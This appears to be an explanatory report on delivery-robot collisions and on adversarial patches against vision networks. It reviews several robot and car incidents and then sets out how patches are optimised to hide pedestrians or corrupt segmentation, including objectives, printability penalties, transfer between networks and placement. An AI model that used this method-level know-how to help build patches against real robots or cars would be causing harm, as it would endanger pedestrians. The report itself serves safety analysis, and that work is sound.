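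Coco's robots carry laser sensors as well as cameras that cover all directions. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, attributed the crash to muted light on a cloudy day, which made the glass difficult to detect through the sensors, and to a remote operator's decision to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. Hansen also said that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". Both statements can be true, since a working sensor can still pick up too little from a clean pane. But a person chose the route, so the crash is weaker evidence about the robot's own software than the Serve crash is. If the operator was relying on the robot's video, they may have overlooked the glass too.

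Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, gave an outside opinion that the cause might be changing light and the presence or absence of reflections on the glass. Dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in winter, and rain can wash it clear again. That fits two crashes in late March, though Kumar was making an informed guess and called the cause "hard to know".

Clear glass is an extreme form of camouflage because a clean pane shows the wall behind it, whereas a grey pushchair merely resembles that wall. Only reflections, dirt and the frame reveal the glass. A clear rain cover on a pushchair should cause less trouble because the seat and child behind it are opaque.

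Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. Both measures depend on knowing where the shelters are, so they would do little about a glass door or temporary screen that isn't on a map. Neither company announced that its robots had become better at detecting glass.

### A misread signal in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. Starship Technologies had developed the robot, which made deliveries for Bolt. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the bus collided with the robot. Loštšin (2026) reported the accident two days later for the public broadcaster ERR, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport, said up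 to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a summary of ERR's coverage.

The Starship delivery robot misread a signal rather than overlooking an obstacle in its path, but the company's explanation still concerns light and pattern. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, lists the causes the company gave: night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, as saying that "exceptional situations do occur".

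If Starship is right, a coincidental pattern caused the error. Nobody designed the advertisement to affect a robot, and the lights would have lined up differently from another position on the pavement. But the explanation fits at least two different errors. Glare from the advertisement may have hidden the red light, or the software may have mistaken a vehicle signal for the pedestrian one. Engineers at the University of Tartu found with their own self-driving car that recognising a traffic light is easier than knowing which lane it applies to, so they recorded the lights on the car's map instead of relying on the camera to match them to lanes.

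A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), adds that Aaviksoo said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. If so, a hardware fault was part of the cause, and a test with the same advertisement and a working sensor might not reproduce the error. But the account retells an Argentine newspaper's article, so the detail is third-hand.

The collision is well established because a camera on the bus filmed it (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*), but what happened next is disputed. Tallinn Transport said that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship replied that, according to its data, the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The Machine Record links only press reports to the case and no regulator or court documents, so the visual cause depends on Starship's own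 account. The company acted on its explanation by routing its robots away from the junction during its investigation and announcing software changes.

### The toddler at a Californian shopping centre

In the best-known case of a public robot striking a small child, a Knightscope K5 security robot hit 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto on 7 July 2016. The robot was five feet tall and weighed 300 pounds (about 136 kilograms). The child had a scraped leg and a swollen foot.

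Crowe (2016) reported both versions of the incident in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. Harwin's mother said the robot hit his head, he fell face down, and the robot kept moving. His parents said it ran over his right foot. Knightscope said the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. According to the company, he then ran backwards into the robot's front quarter, and the robot stopped.

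The K5 had a video camera, thermal imaging, a laser range finder and radar, and Knightscope also listed sonar among its nearly 30 sensors. Neither version of events mentions colour, pattern or light. In the company's account, the robot steered away from the boy, so it had detected him but failed to predict where he would go next. The mother's account is consistent with the robot either missing him or detecting him and stopping too late.

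Knightscope pointed out that the robot had registered no vibration alert and that its motors had not faulted, as they would on meeting an obstacle. This is poor evidence that the contact was harmless, because a toddler weighs less than a tenth as much as the robot and may not push back hard enough to trigger either signal. Neither fact shows what the cameras had picked up. A visual cause is possible, but the published accounts give no evidence of one.

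### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a test of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Automotive Dive reported that the cars were a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. Researchers drove them at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy, in conditions ranging from no lighting to a lit road. According to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*, the dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes.

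Carscoops reported that the Honda slowed when the dummy wore black or white but hit it whenever it wore anything reflective. The Mazda slowed for the reflective jacket but failed to detect the dummy in reflective strips. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one, when the dummy wore the strips and the road lighting was 10 lux, roughly that of an ordinary lit street.

This is much stronger evidence than an accident report because the researchers varied the clothing deliberately. Darkness alone cannot explain why the Honda slowed for a dummy in black but not for one in a reflective jacket. The Subaru's results show that a production car can cope with the same clothes, so the failure depends on the particular system, as one would expect of a pattern coincidence. The Subaru failed once, under street lighting, although it had stopped for the same strips without street lighting. That single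 trial could be a fluke, but it is a reason not to assume that more light always helps.

The test measured whether each car slowed or stopped, so it did not establish what went wrong inside the cars. A car that fails to brake may have missed the dummy, detected it as something else, or detected it too late. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, so under headlamps they can appear far brighter than the person wearing them. A plausible explanation is that the strips leave the rest of the body too dark to recognise, but an outside test of the whole car cannot confirm this.

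In 2025, the motoring association AAA tested four vehicles with a robotic adult pedestrian, also at 25 mph. At night the systems avoided 60% of impacts, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test. High-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance and sometimes caused a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

David Kidd, an IIHS researcher, told Streetsblog that governments should still recommend reflective clothing because human drivers do see it (*Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People*, 2025). Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025), so at night a pedestrian still depends mainly on the driver.

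The IIHS tested cars, so its result only suggests a possible risk for robots. A delivery robot moves far more slowly than these cars, so its software has more frames in which to detect a person. But a robot with a lamp mounted close to its camera would get strong reflections from the trim on a pushchair. Robot makers could cheaply repeat the IIHS test with a pushchair in place of the dummy, covering the trim in half of the runs.

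### A white trailer against a bright sky

The crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 is the case most often cited as an example of camouflage on the road. A Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when a lorry turned left across its path. The driver died when the car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, losing its roof.

Tesla said after the crash that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky". *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released* includes this statement and lists the system's sensors as radar, cameras and ultrasound. Radar does not respond to colour or to the brightness of the sky, so the explanation can at most explain why the cameras missed the trailer.

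The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The board confirmed that neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes had activated. It gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods. The statement of probable cause mentions neither the trailer's colour nor the sky.

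The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own inquiry into 43,781 Tesla cars and closed it in January 2017 (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). It found no defect in the braking system or Autopilot, but noted that automatic brakes across the industry at that time could not reliably handle vehicles crossing the car's path. It also calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at 74 mph.

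The regulator's point about crossing vehicles weakens the case for camouflage. If the automatic brakes of that period could not be relied on to react to a crossing trailer, the car might have hit a dark one too. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (NTSB, 2020) describes another Tesla that drove under a crossing semitrailer, in Delray Beach in March 2019. The second crash makes the crossing path a plausible common factor, but poor contrast, which was Tesla's explanation, may still have contributed to the 2016 crash at Williston.

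### Pushchairs, patches and missing reports

None of these cases involves a pushchair or a deliberate adversarial patch, and neither do the five incidents listed in AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies*. One is the Tallinn collision. The others involved a scuffed car in Texas, an injured university employee in Arizona, a robot that got stuck in a planter and fell down stairs in Los Angeles, and a robot that a freight train ran over in Oregon. Five incidents from one company are far too few to conclude that no robot has hit a pushchair, or that nobody has caused an accident with a patch.

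The Arizona injury shows how easily an incident can escape public notice. In September 2023 a Starship robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked an employee over, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. Campus police filed the matter as an information report with no crime (Van Buhler, 2023, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*). It reached the AI Incident Database a year later, after journalists obtained the police report for 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize*. In the Texas case, Starship reportedly refused to release the video (AI Incident Database, *Incident 289*). Harwin Cheng's parents said a guard had told them that the K5 hurt another child days earlier, while Knightscope said no earlier incidents had been reported.

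Databases that draw on news coverage have the same gaps and can add errors. A language model wrote the summary in OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* from press articles. The summary attributes crashes in Chicago and Valence to the robots' navigation systems and omits the remote operator whom Coco held partly responsible. The Chicago crashes drew attention because videos of broken glass went viral. A robot that bumps a pushchair and leaves no mark would probably draw no attention. However, Chicago residents have been able to report concerns about robots through the city's 311 service since December 2025.

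A rough calculation shows how much under-reporting matters. Suppose a fleet has covered a million miles, about the distance Coco gives for its robots, with no reported pushchair strikes. If every strike led to a report, the true rate would be below about 3 per million miles, with 95% confidence. If only one strike in ten did, that limit would rise to about 30. Neither limit can be converted into a risk per encounter, because nobody publishes how many pushchairs the robots pass.

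Accidents caused by a patch would be even harder to find. The miss would look ordinary in the robot's log, and whoever put up the poster or sticker could remove it before anyone inspected the scene. An operator who did not suspect a patch would have little reason to search the camera frames for one and could easily record the accident as an unexplained collision.

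## What is an adversarial patch, and why does it work?

Adversarial patches grew out of research on changes to images that are too faint for people to notice. In 2013 a team led by Christian Szegedy found that slightly altering the pixels of a photograph could make a neural network name the wrong object. Networks with different designs often misclassified the same altered picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to compute such changes and found that even very simple classifiers are vulnerable. One classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. The rate rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable.

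Such changes are of little use against a robot, because the attacker would have to alter the image after the camera records it. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, point out that someone with that much access would have more effective ways to attack the system. An attacker can print the altered picture without such access, but early prints often stopped working when the angle or light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by including such variation in the calculation. They 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

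In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a bright, printable sticker instead of trying to make the change invisible. The patch is universal, meaning it is designed to work in any scene. A network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but once the sticker was beside the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

Two years later, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch to hide people from a detector, YOLOv2. This was harder than earlier attacks on stop signs because people vary far more in appearance. The researchers digitally added patches to people the detector had found in ordinary photographs. The detector still found 87% of them with a patch of random noise, but only 26% with the most effective computed patch.

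### A classifier with six pixels

A very small classifier is enough to show the principle. It takes six brightness values between 0 and 1 and computes

score = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄ + 2*x*₅ − 2*x*₆ − 0.3

A score above zero means "obstacle", and any other score means "pavement". The weights, which are the numbers that multiply the pixel values, add up to zero, so an evenly grey surface of any brightness scores −0.3.

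| What the pixels show | Pixel values | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50 | Obstacle |
| Plain pavement | 0.50 in all six | −0.30 | Pavement |
| Object, every pixel changed by 0.07 | 0.73, 0.47, 0.43, 0.37, 0.53, 0.57 | −0.06 | Pavement |
| Object with a grey sticker | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 | Obstacle |
| Object with a computed patch | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.00, 1.00 | −1.70 | Pavement |
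| Camouflaged object | 0.59, 0.47, 0.50, 0.44, 0.53, 0.50 | −0.06 | Pavement |

In the third row, every pixel with a positive weight is slightly darker and every pixel with a negative weight is slightly brighter, so all six changes lower the score, by 0.56 in total. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel out. With 600 pixels and similar weights, the coordinated effect would be 100 times as large, but the typical random effect would be only 10 times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why tiny changes can mislead a classifier with many inputs.

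A patch changes fewer pixels, but it changes each one much more. The grey sticker covers two of the picture's six pixels, yet the object still counts as an obstacle, so covering those pixels is not enough to cause a miss. The computed patch covers the same two pixels with black and white. The four untouched pixels still add 0.6 to the "obstacle" score, but the patch subtracts 2.

Unlike this classifier, real networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why they are so easy to mislead. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between a picture and its adversarial version. It found more departures from linearity toward the adversarial version than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption.

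A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap. If one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those 50 by 0.2 raises the first by 1. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small models with more overlap were generally easier to mislead, and that training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the effect of such training. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

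*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation with an older one, that networks also learn patterns that predict the right label in ordinary pictures but that small changes can destroy. Training against attacks makes a network drop these patterns, which leaves fewer features to overlap. Gorton and Lewis studied faint changes to whole inputs, so their results apply to patches only by analogy.

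### How a program computes a patch

Most methods solve some version of this problem:

*p*\* = argmax over *p* of E over *x*, *t*, *l* of [ *L*( *f*( *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*, *l*) ), *y* ) ]

- *p* is the patch, a small grid of colours, and *p*\* is the best one.
- *x* is a picture from a collection of scenes, and *y* is the correct answer for it.
- *t* is a random change to the patch's size, angle or lighting, and *l* is its location in the picture.
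- *A* applies the change and pastes the patch into the picture.
- *f* is the network, and *L* measures its error. *L* is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.
- E is the average over all these scenes, changes and locations.

This attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, such as Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, the program maximises the probability of one chosen wrong answer.

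The program usually starts from random colours. It pastes the patch into a batch of scenes with random changes and runs the network. For every pixel of the patch, it calculates how much a slightly higher value would raise or lower the average error. These numbers together form the gradient. The program moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, keeps the values between 0 and 1, and repeats with new scenes. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Engineers use the same calculation to train a network, but they adjust the weights instead of the image.

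Athalye and colleagues introduced averaging over random changes, which is called expectation over transformation. The six-pixel classifier shows why this helps. If the black and white patch shifts one pixel to the left, the score rises to 1.6, and the object is easier to detect than with no patch. A patch computed for both positions has the values 0 and 0.175 and scores −0.05 in each. It hides the object in both positions, but by a much smaller margin than the patch made for one position, which scores −1.7 there. Athalye and colleagues found a similar trade-off with real networks. They generally had to alter the object more to cover a wider range of views.

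A printed patch must also survive the printer and the camera. Thys and colleagues minimised the detector's score plus two penalties:

total = detector's score + α × (unprintable colour) + β × (roughness)

The colour penalty sums the distance from each pixel of the patch to the nearest printable colour. The roughness penalty, called total variation, sums √((*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²) over the pixels, comparing each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right. Without this penalty, the program may produce fine speckle that a camera blurs away at a distance. The factors α and β set the weights of the two penalties.

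A patch's effectiveness also depends on which of the detector's scores it is designed to lower. When Thys and colleagues lowered only the score for "person", the detector still found 78% of the people. That approach tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear. A robot that brakes for any object would still stop for a person misclassified this way. The patch that left only 26% of people detected instead lowered the score for there being any object.

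### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs the network's weights and structure to calculate the gradient exactly. Having both is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access has neither, but can try many patches and learn from the network's outputs. *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes that the earliest patch attacks were white-box and that a later one used this kind of trial and error.

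An attacker can also compute the patch on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. The patch worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster, but a reliable black-box patch had to be much larger than one made for a single picture with full access to the network.

Until recently, an adversarial patch made for one segmentation network had very little effect on others. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) computed a separate patch for each of seven networks. The patch for PIDNet-L lowered that network's mean IoU to 79%, from 90% with a random patch, but changed the other six networks' scores by at most 0.2 points.

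A year later, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, computed one patch using a small PIDNet and a transformer together. They had not used PIDNet-L, a close relative of the small PIDNet, in the computation, but the patch cut its score from 90% to 75%. BiSeNetV1, which has a different design, fell less, from 71% to 64%. Aggarwal and colleagues did not print the patch, but their result still weakens the case for relying on a network's secrecy as protection, especially if the network is a variant of a public one.

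### Why segmentation is harder to mislead

A classifier assigns one label to each picture, so a patch only has to change that label. A segmentation model labels each pixel, so hiding the 40-by-60-pixel pushchair from the earlier example would mean changing up to 2,400 labels at once. If a third of those pixels kept an obstacle label, the robot would probably still mark the spot as occupied.

The calculation also has to weight pixels suitably. The average error over all pixels can keep rising without adding new mistakes, because the error can grow at pixels the network already mislabels. Shekhar and colleagues therefore counted only pixels that the network still labelled correctly. Rossolini and colleagues counted both kinds, giving more weight to the correctly labelled pixels at first and shifting it to the mislabelled ones as their number grew.

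Hiding one class is harder than causing any error. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, write the targeted aim as two sums to minimise:

Σ over *i* in *F* of *J*(goal*ᵢ*, output*ᵢ*) + Σ over *i* outside *F* of *J*(previous*ᵢ*, output*ᵢ*)

*F* is the set of pixels to relabel, and *J* measures how far the network's output is from a given label. The first sum pushes the chosen pixels towards a false label, such as that of the background beside a pedestrian. The second keeps the labels of all other pixels unchanged. An untargeted patch can succeed by making the network label road as fence or wall as sky, whichever is easiest.

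A universal patch that hides pedestrians is also difficult to make because people stand in different places in every picture. The same pattern must hide one person on the left in one scene and two on the right in the next. Rossolini and colleagues found this very difficult, and their universal patches barely changed the predictions for pedestrians on two of three networks.

An attacker who doesn't care whether the network labels the rest of the picture correctly could leave out the second sum. But if the patch also makes the network label pavement as wall, the robot will probably stop, so a large drop in the network's average score does not mean that the robot would hit anything.

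### How a patch affects pixels it does not cover

An adversarial patch can change the labels a segmentation model assigns to areas far from the patch. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes one method that does this, IPatch. Brown and colleagues had earlier expected that a segmentation model would label a toaster patch "toaster" and that the labels in the rest of the image would not change.

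In a convolutional network, the label of a pixel depends on an area around it called the receptive field. Ten layers of 3-by-3 filters give each output pixel a field of 21 by 21 input pixels, and shrinking the image between layers widens the field much faster. A patch can affect a pixel's label only if it is inside that pixel's field, but it does not have to touch the object. Many networks are designed to use context from most or all of the image.

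Nakka and Salzmann tested how a network's use of context affects its vulnerability to attack. They made faint changes to the static background of 512-by-1024 street images, at least 100 pixels from any moving object, to try to get the vehicles labelled as background. The attack relabelled 0% of the target pixels on a simple convolutional network that uses little context, and 43% to 65% on three networks that use more. It relabelled only 3% on a fourth, which widens its receptive field by spacing out the filters, so vulnerability also depends on how a network gathers context. The changes could extend over much of the background, a far larger area than a single poster would cover.

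Rossolini et al. and Shekhar et al. both found that in fast convolutional networks, most of the errors a patch caused stayed near it, but in the transformer that Shekhar et al. tested, the errors reached distant parts of the picture.

Transformers spread information through attention. For each region of the picture, the network scores how relevant every other region is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information in those proportions. Suppose there are 196 regions and all the scores are 0. Each region then has a weight of 0.5%. The weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so if a patch raises the score of its own region to 8, that region's weight becomes

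*e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + 195) = 94%

The other 195 regions, including any that show a pushchair, share the remaining 6%. If this happens for every region that computes such scores, information from the patch dominates the whole image.

In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues designed patches to draw attention in this way. With white-box access, patches covering 0.5% of the picture lowered one transformer's classification accuracy to 0%. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) supports the explanation, since it found that limiting how strongly attention could concentrate on one region made a transformer more resistant. It also found that a patch lost its effect when it moved one pixel out of alignment with the transformer's grid of regions. A patch computed for one exact position may therefore fail in front of a moving camera.

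Results differ on whether convolutional networks or transformers are more vulnerable to patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches succeeded against two transformers on less than 1% of images and against SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on 58%. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for convolutional detectors misled transformers 40% to 99.97% of the time, depending on the model. That study did not test random patterns for comparison, so some of the errors may have occurred because the patch covered part of the image.

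The type of attack probably explains some of the disagreement. Lovisotto and colleagues found that standard gradient steps make little use of a transformer's attention, because the attention weights often barely respond to small changes in the patch. A transformer that resists a standard attack may therefore still fail against one that targets its attention.

### How a patch differs from camouflage

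In the six-pixel example, the camouflaged object and the patched object both receive the label "pavement". Camouflage shrinks every difference between the object and the pavement to 30% of its original size, which weakens the evidence for an obstacle and brings the score to −0.06, just below the threshold. The patch instead leaves most of that evidence in place and outweighs it with a stronger false signal.

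With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the classifier gives the camouflaged object a 51% chance of being pavement, real pavement 57%, and the patched object 85%. Checks that flag uncertain labels can already miss camouflage, so they would be even less likely to catch the patched object.

Rossolini and colleagues found evidence of such a strong signal inside real networks. Effective patches drove a network's internal features well above their normal range, while patches computed to keep the features within that range had little more effect than a random pattern. Brown and colleagues suggest that a patch misleads a classifier because it is more prominent to the network than any real object. A classifier learns to name one item per picture, even when several are present, so it learns to pick out the most prominent one.

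Brown and colleagues disguised patches to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and these kept much of their effect.

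## Can a patch make a segmentation network lose a pedestrian?

In digital tests, attackers could roughly halve a segmentation network's score on pedestrians when they knew both the network and the exact image. Universal patches, which are designed to work across many images, have had much less effect on that score. Most of these tests used patches pasted into Cityscapes images, which were taken from a car.

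### One picture or every street

Rossolini and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2022, on three networks fast enough to use in a moving car: ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet. They computed patches to make the networks give every pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel of another class, so that a person standing against a wall would be labelled as wall. They found this very difficult with a single patch and used pairs that together covered 8.6% of the image. The table gives the IoU of the pedestrian class before and after the attack.

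| Network | Patches computed for one picture | Universal patches |
|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| BiSeNet | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.70 |
| DDRNet | 0.65 → 0.26 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

The middle column averages 100 attacks, each tested on the same picture used to compute it. These attacks lowered the pedestrian score by 46% to 60% of its starting value. The universal patches were tested on pictures not used to compute them, and they lowered the score by only 1% to 18%. The starting values differ, perhaps because the middle column averages single pictures, some of which show only small, distant people.

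Universal patches can work well against other classes. When designed to make networks label road as pavement, they cut DDRNet's road score from 0.98 to 0.12 and BiSeNet's from 0.98 to 0.37, though ICNet's fell only to 0.94. Road, unlike pedestrians, fills much the same part of nearly every driving picture. A car would probably brake if its network labelled the road ahead as pavement, but a delivery robot treats pavement as open ground, so the same error could lead it off the kerb.

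Universal patches may have worked poorly against pedestrians because the task is hard, or just because the program computed poor patches. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, separated these explanations using simulated aerial images. They placed a 2-metre decal on a vehicle's roof to stop SegFormer, a transformer, from labelling the vehicle. They kept the attack's objective the same but computed some decals for a single picture and others for a collection of vehicles.

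On 24 test pictures, the picture-specific decals removed 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal, while a universal decal removed 6.5%. Another universal decal removed only slightly more of the vehicles used to compute it than of new ones (3.3% against 2.2%), so the main difficulty was making one pattern work for every vehicle, height and position, rather than making it work on unfamiliar vehicles. The percentages do not apply to pedestrians seen from the ground, but the experiment makes it less likely that Rossolini and colleagues simply had a weak program.

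A moving robot's camera rarely records the same picture twice, so an attacker in a public place cannot prepare for one exact frame. But many robots repeat the same routes, which narrows the range of scenes an attacker has to prepare for.

### Any error, and a known street corner

Rossolini and colleagues also computed untargeted universal patches, which are easier to make, and compared them with random patterns of the same size. The table gives the mIoU over all classes, first with the random pattern and then with the computed patch, excluding the pixels under the patches.

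| Patches | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, covering 2.1% of the image | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| One, covering 8.6% | 0.75 → 0.43 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.76 → 0.53 |
| Two, covering 8.6% in total | 0.68 → 0.21 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.35 |

At the larger size, two patches did more damage than one of the same total area. In these networks, most errors occur near a patch, so two patches can cause errors in two parts of the image.

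The team then tested an attacker who knows the location. They added billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres to three streets in CARLA, a driving simulator, and retrained the networks on simulated images. For each street, they took 150 pictures from different positions and used the exact geometry to fit the patch to the billboard in every view. They then put the finished patch on the billboard and scored the networks on 100 new pictures.

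One billboard lowered the mIoU by 0.02 to 0.13 compared with a random pattern, depending on the network and street. Two billboards, with twice the total area, lowered it by 0.02 to 0.16. Patches worked better when they were computed for the street where they were placed. In the worst case, BiSeNet's mIoU was 0.39 with two random patterns, 0.37 with patches computed for random positions, and 0.23 with patches computed for that street.

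These effects are much smaller than those on Cityscapes, partly because the billboards took up less of the view. A robot might pass much closer to a poster than a car does to a billboard. A poster half a metre wide, seen from 1 metre, spans the same angle as a billboard 7.5 metres wide seen from 15 metres.

The simulator also showed that some patches worked only on flat pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same laboratory, included some patches computed for a fixed position at the image centre, without random changes in size or place. On Cityscapes, the largest of these cut DDRNet's mIoU to 0.09, compared with 0.45 for a patch computed with random changes and 0.65 for a random pattern. In the simulator, patches computed without random changes lowered the score by at most 0.02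 on any network. A patch that is highly effective on digital images may therefore have almost no effect on a real wall.

### From one network to another

The attackers who made the patches above had full access to the network. Without that access, an attacker can try a patch made for a different network, but the seven patches by Shekhar and colleagues, each 200 by 200 pixels (1.9% of the image), had almost no effect when used this way. In all 42 pairings, mIoU changed by at most 0.003, and it sometimes rose. The patch made for SegFormer, for example, cut that network's mIoU from 0.81 to 0.45 but left the six convolutional networks almost unchanged.

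Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, give two reasons why attacks on segmentation transfer so poorly between networks. First, segmentation networks use the surroundings to correct their labels. If an attack disturbs the pixels of a motorcycle, the rider still makes the label "motorcycle" likely. Second, networks rely on different parts of the same object, so an attack computed on one network can miss the parts that matter to another. Song and colleagues reduced both problems by showing the network only random rectangles of the picture while computing the attack. This raised the success rate on other networks by 8.55% on average over the best earlier method. They used faint noise across whole pictures, so their explanation applies to patches only by analogy.

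Aggarwal and colleagues computed OmniPatch, a universal patch, on two networks. Their program starts with SegFormer alone and adds PIDNet-S, a small convolutional network, halfway through. A change to the patch that increases one network's error can reduce the other's, so the program applies a penalty whenever the two networks' gradients point in different directions. Without this penalty, PIDNet-L would have scored 0.79 instead of 0.75.

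The table compares the two studies. Both used patches of the same size.

| Network | Random pattern | Patch made for this network (Shekhar and colleagues) | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| SegFormer | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

In digital tests, OmniPatch lowered mIoU relative to clean images by 9% for SegFormer, 17% for PIDNet-L, and 10% to 16% for the other four networks. The SegFormer figures are not directly comparable with the rest, because Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink the images for that network, whose mIoU was only 0.74 before the attack.

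On PIDNet-L, OmniPatch did more damage than the patch that Shekhar and colleagues had made specifically for that network. Much of this advantage came from the patch's position. Shekhar and colleagues always put their patches in the centre of the image, while Aggarwal and colleagues put theirs where SegFormer's predictions were least certain. With OmniPatch in the centre too, the four networks that the program had never used scored about 4 points lower than with the older patch made for PIDNet-S. With OmniPatch in the chosen position, they scored 7 to 15 points lower. The patch therefore does transfer, but the headline figures reflect both a better pattern and a better position.

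### Where in the picture the patch appears

SegFormer's predictions were least certain around poles. They may also be uncertain around pushchairs, whose thin frame tubes look similar, but Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effect on average scores, not on nearby objects.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied position much more thoroughly, but for classifiers that name one object per picture. Their benchmark, PatchMap, moves ten existing patches across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels. When one of these patches covered 5% of the picture, at least one position caused an error in 94% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly. Even when they shrank the patch to 10 by 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the picture, at least one position caused an error in 71% of them.

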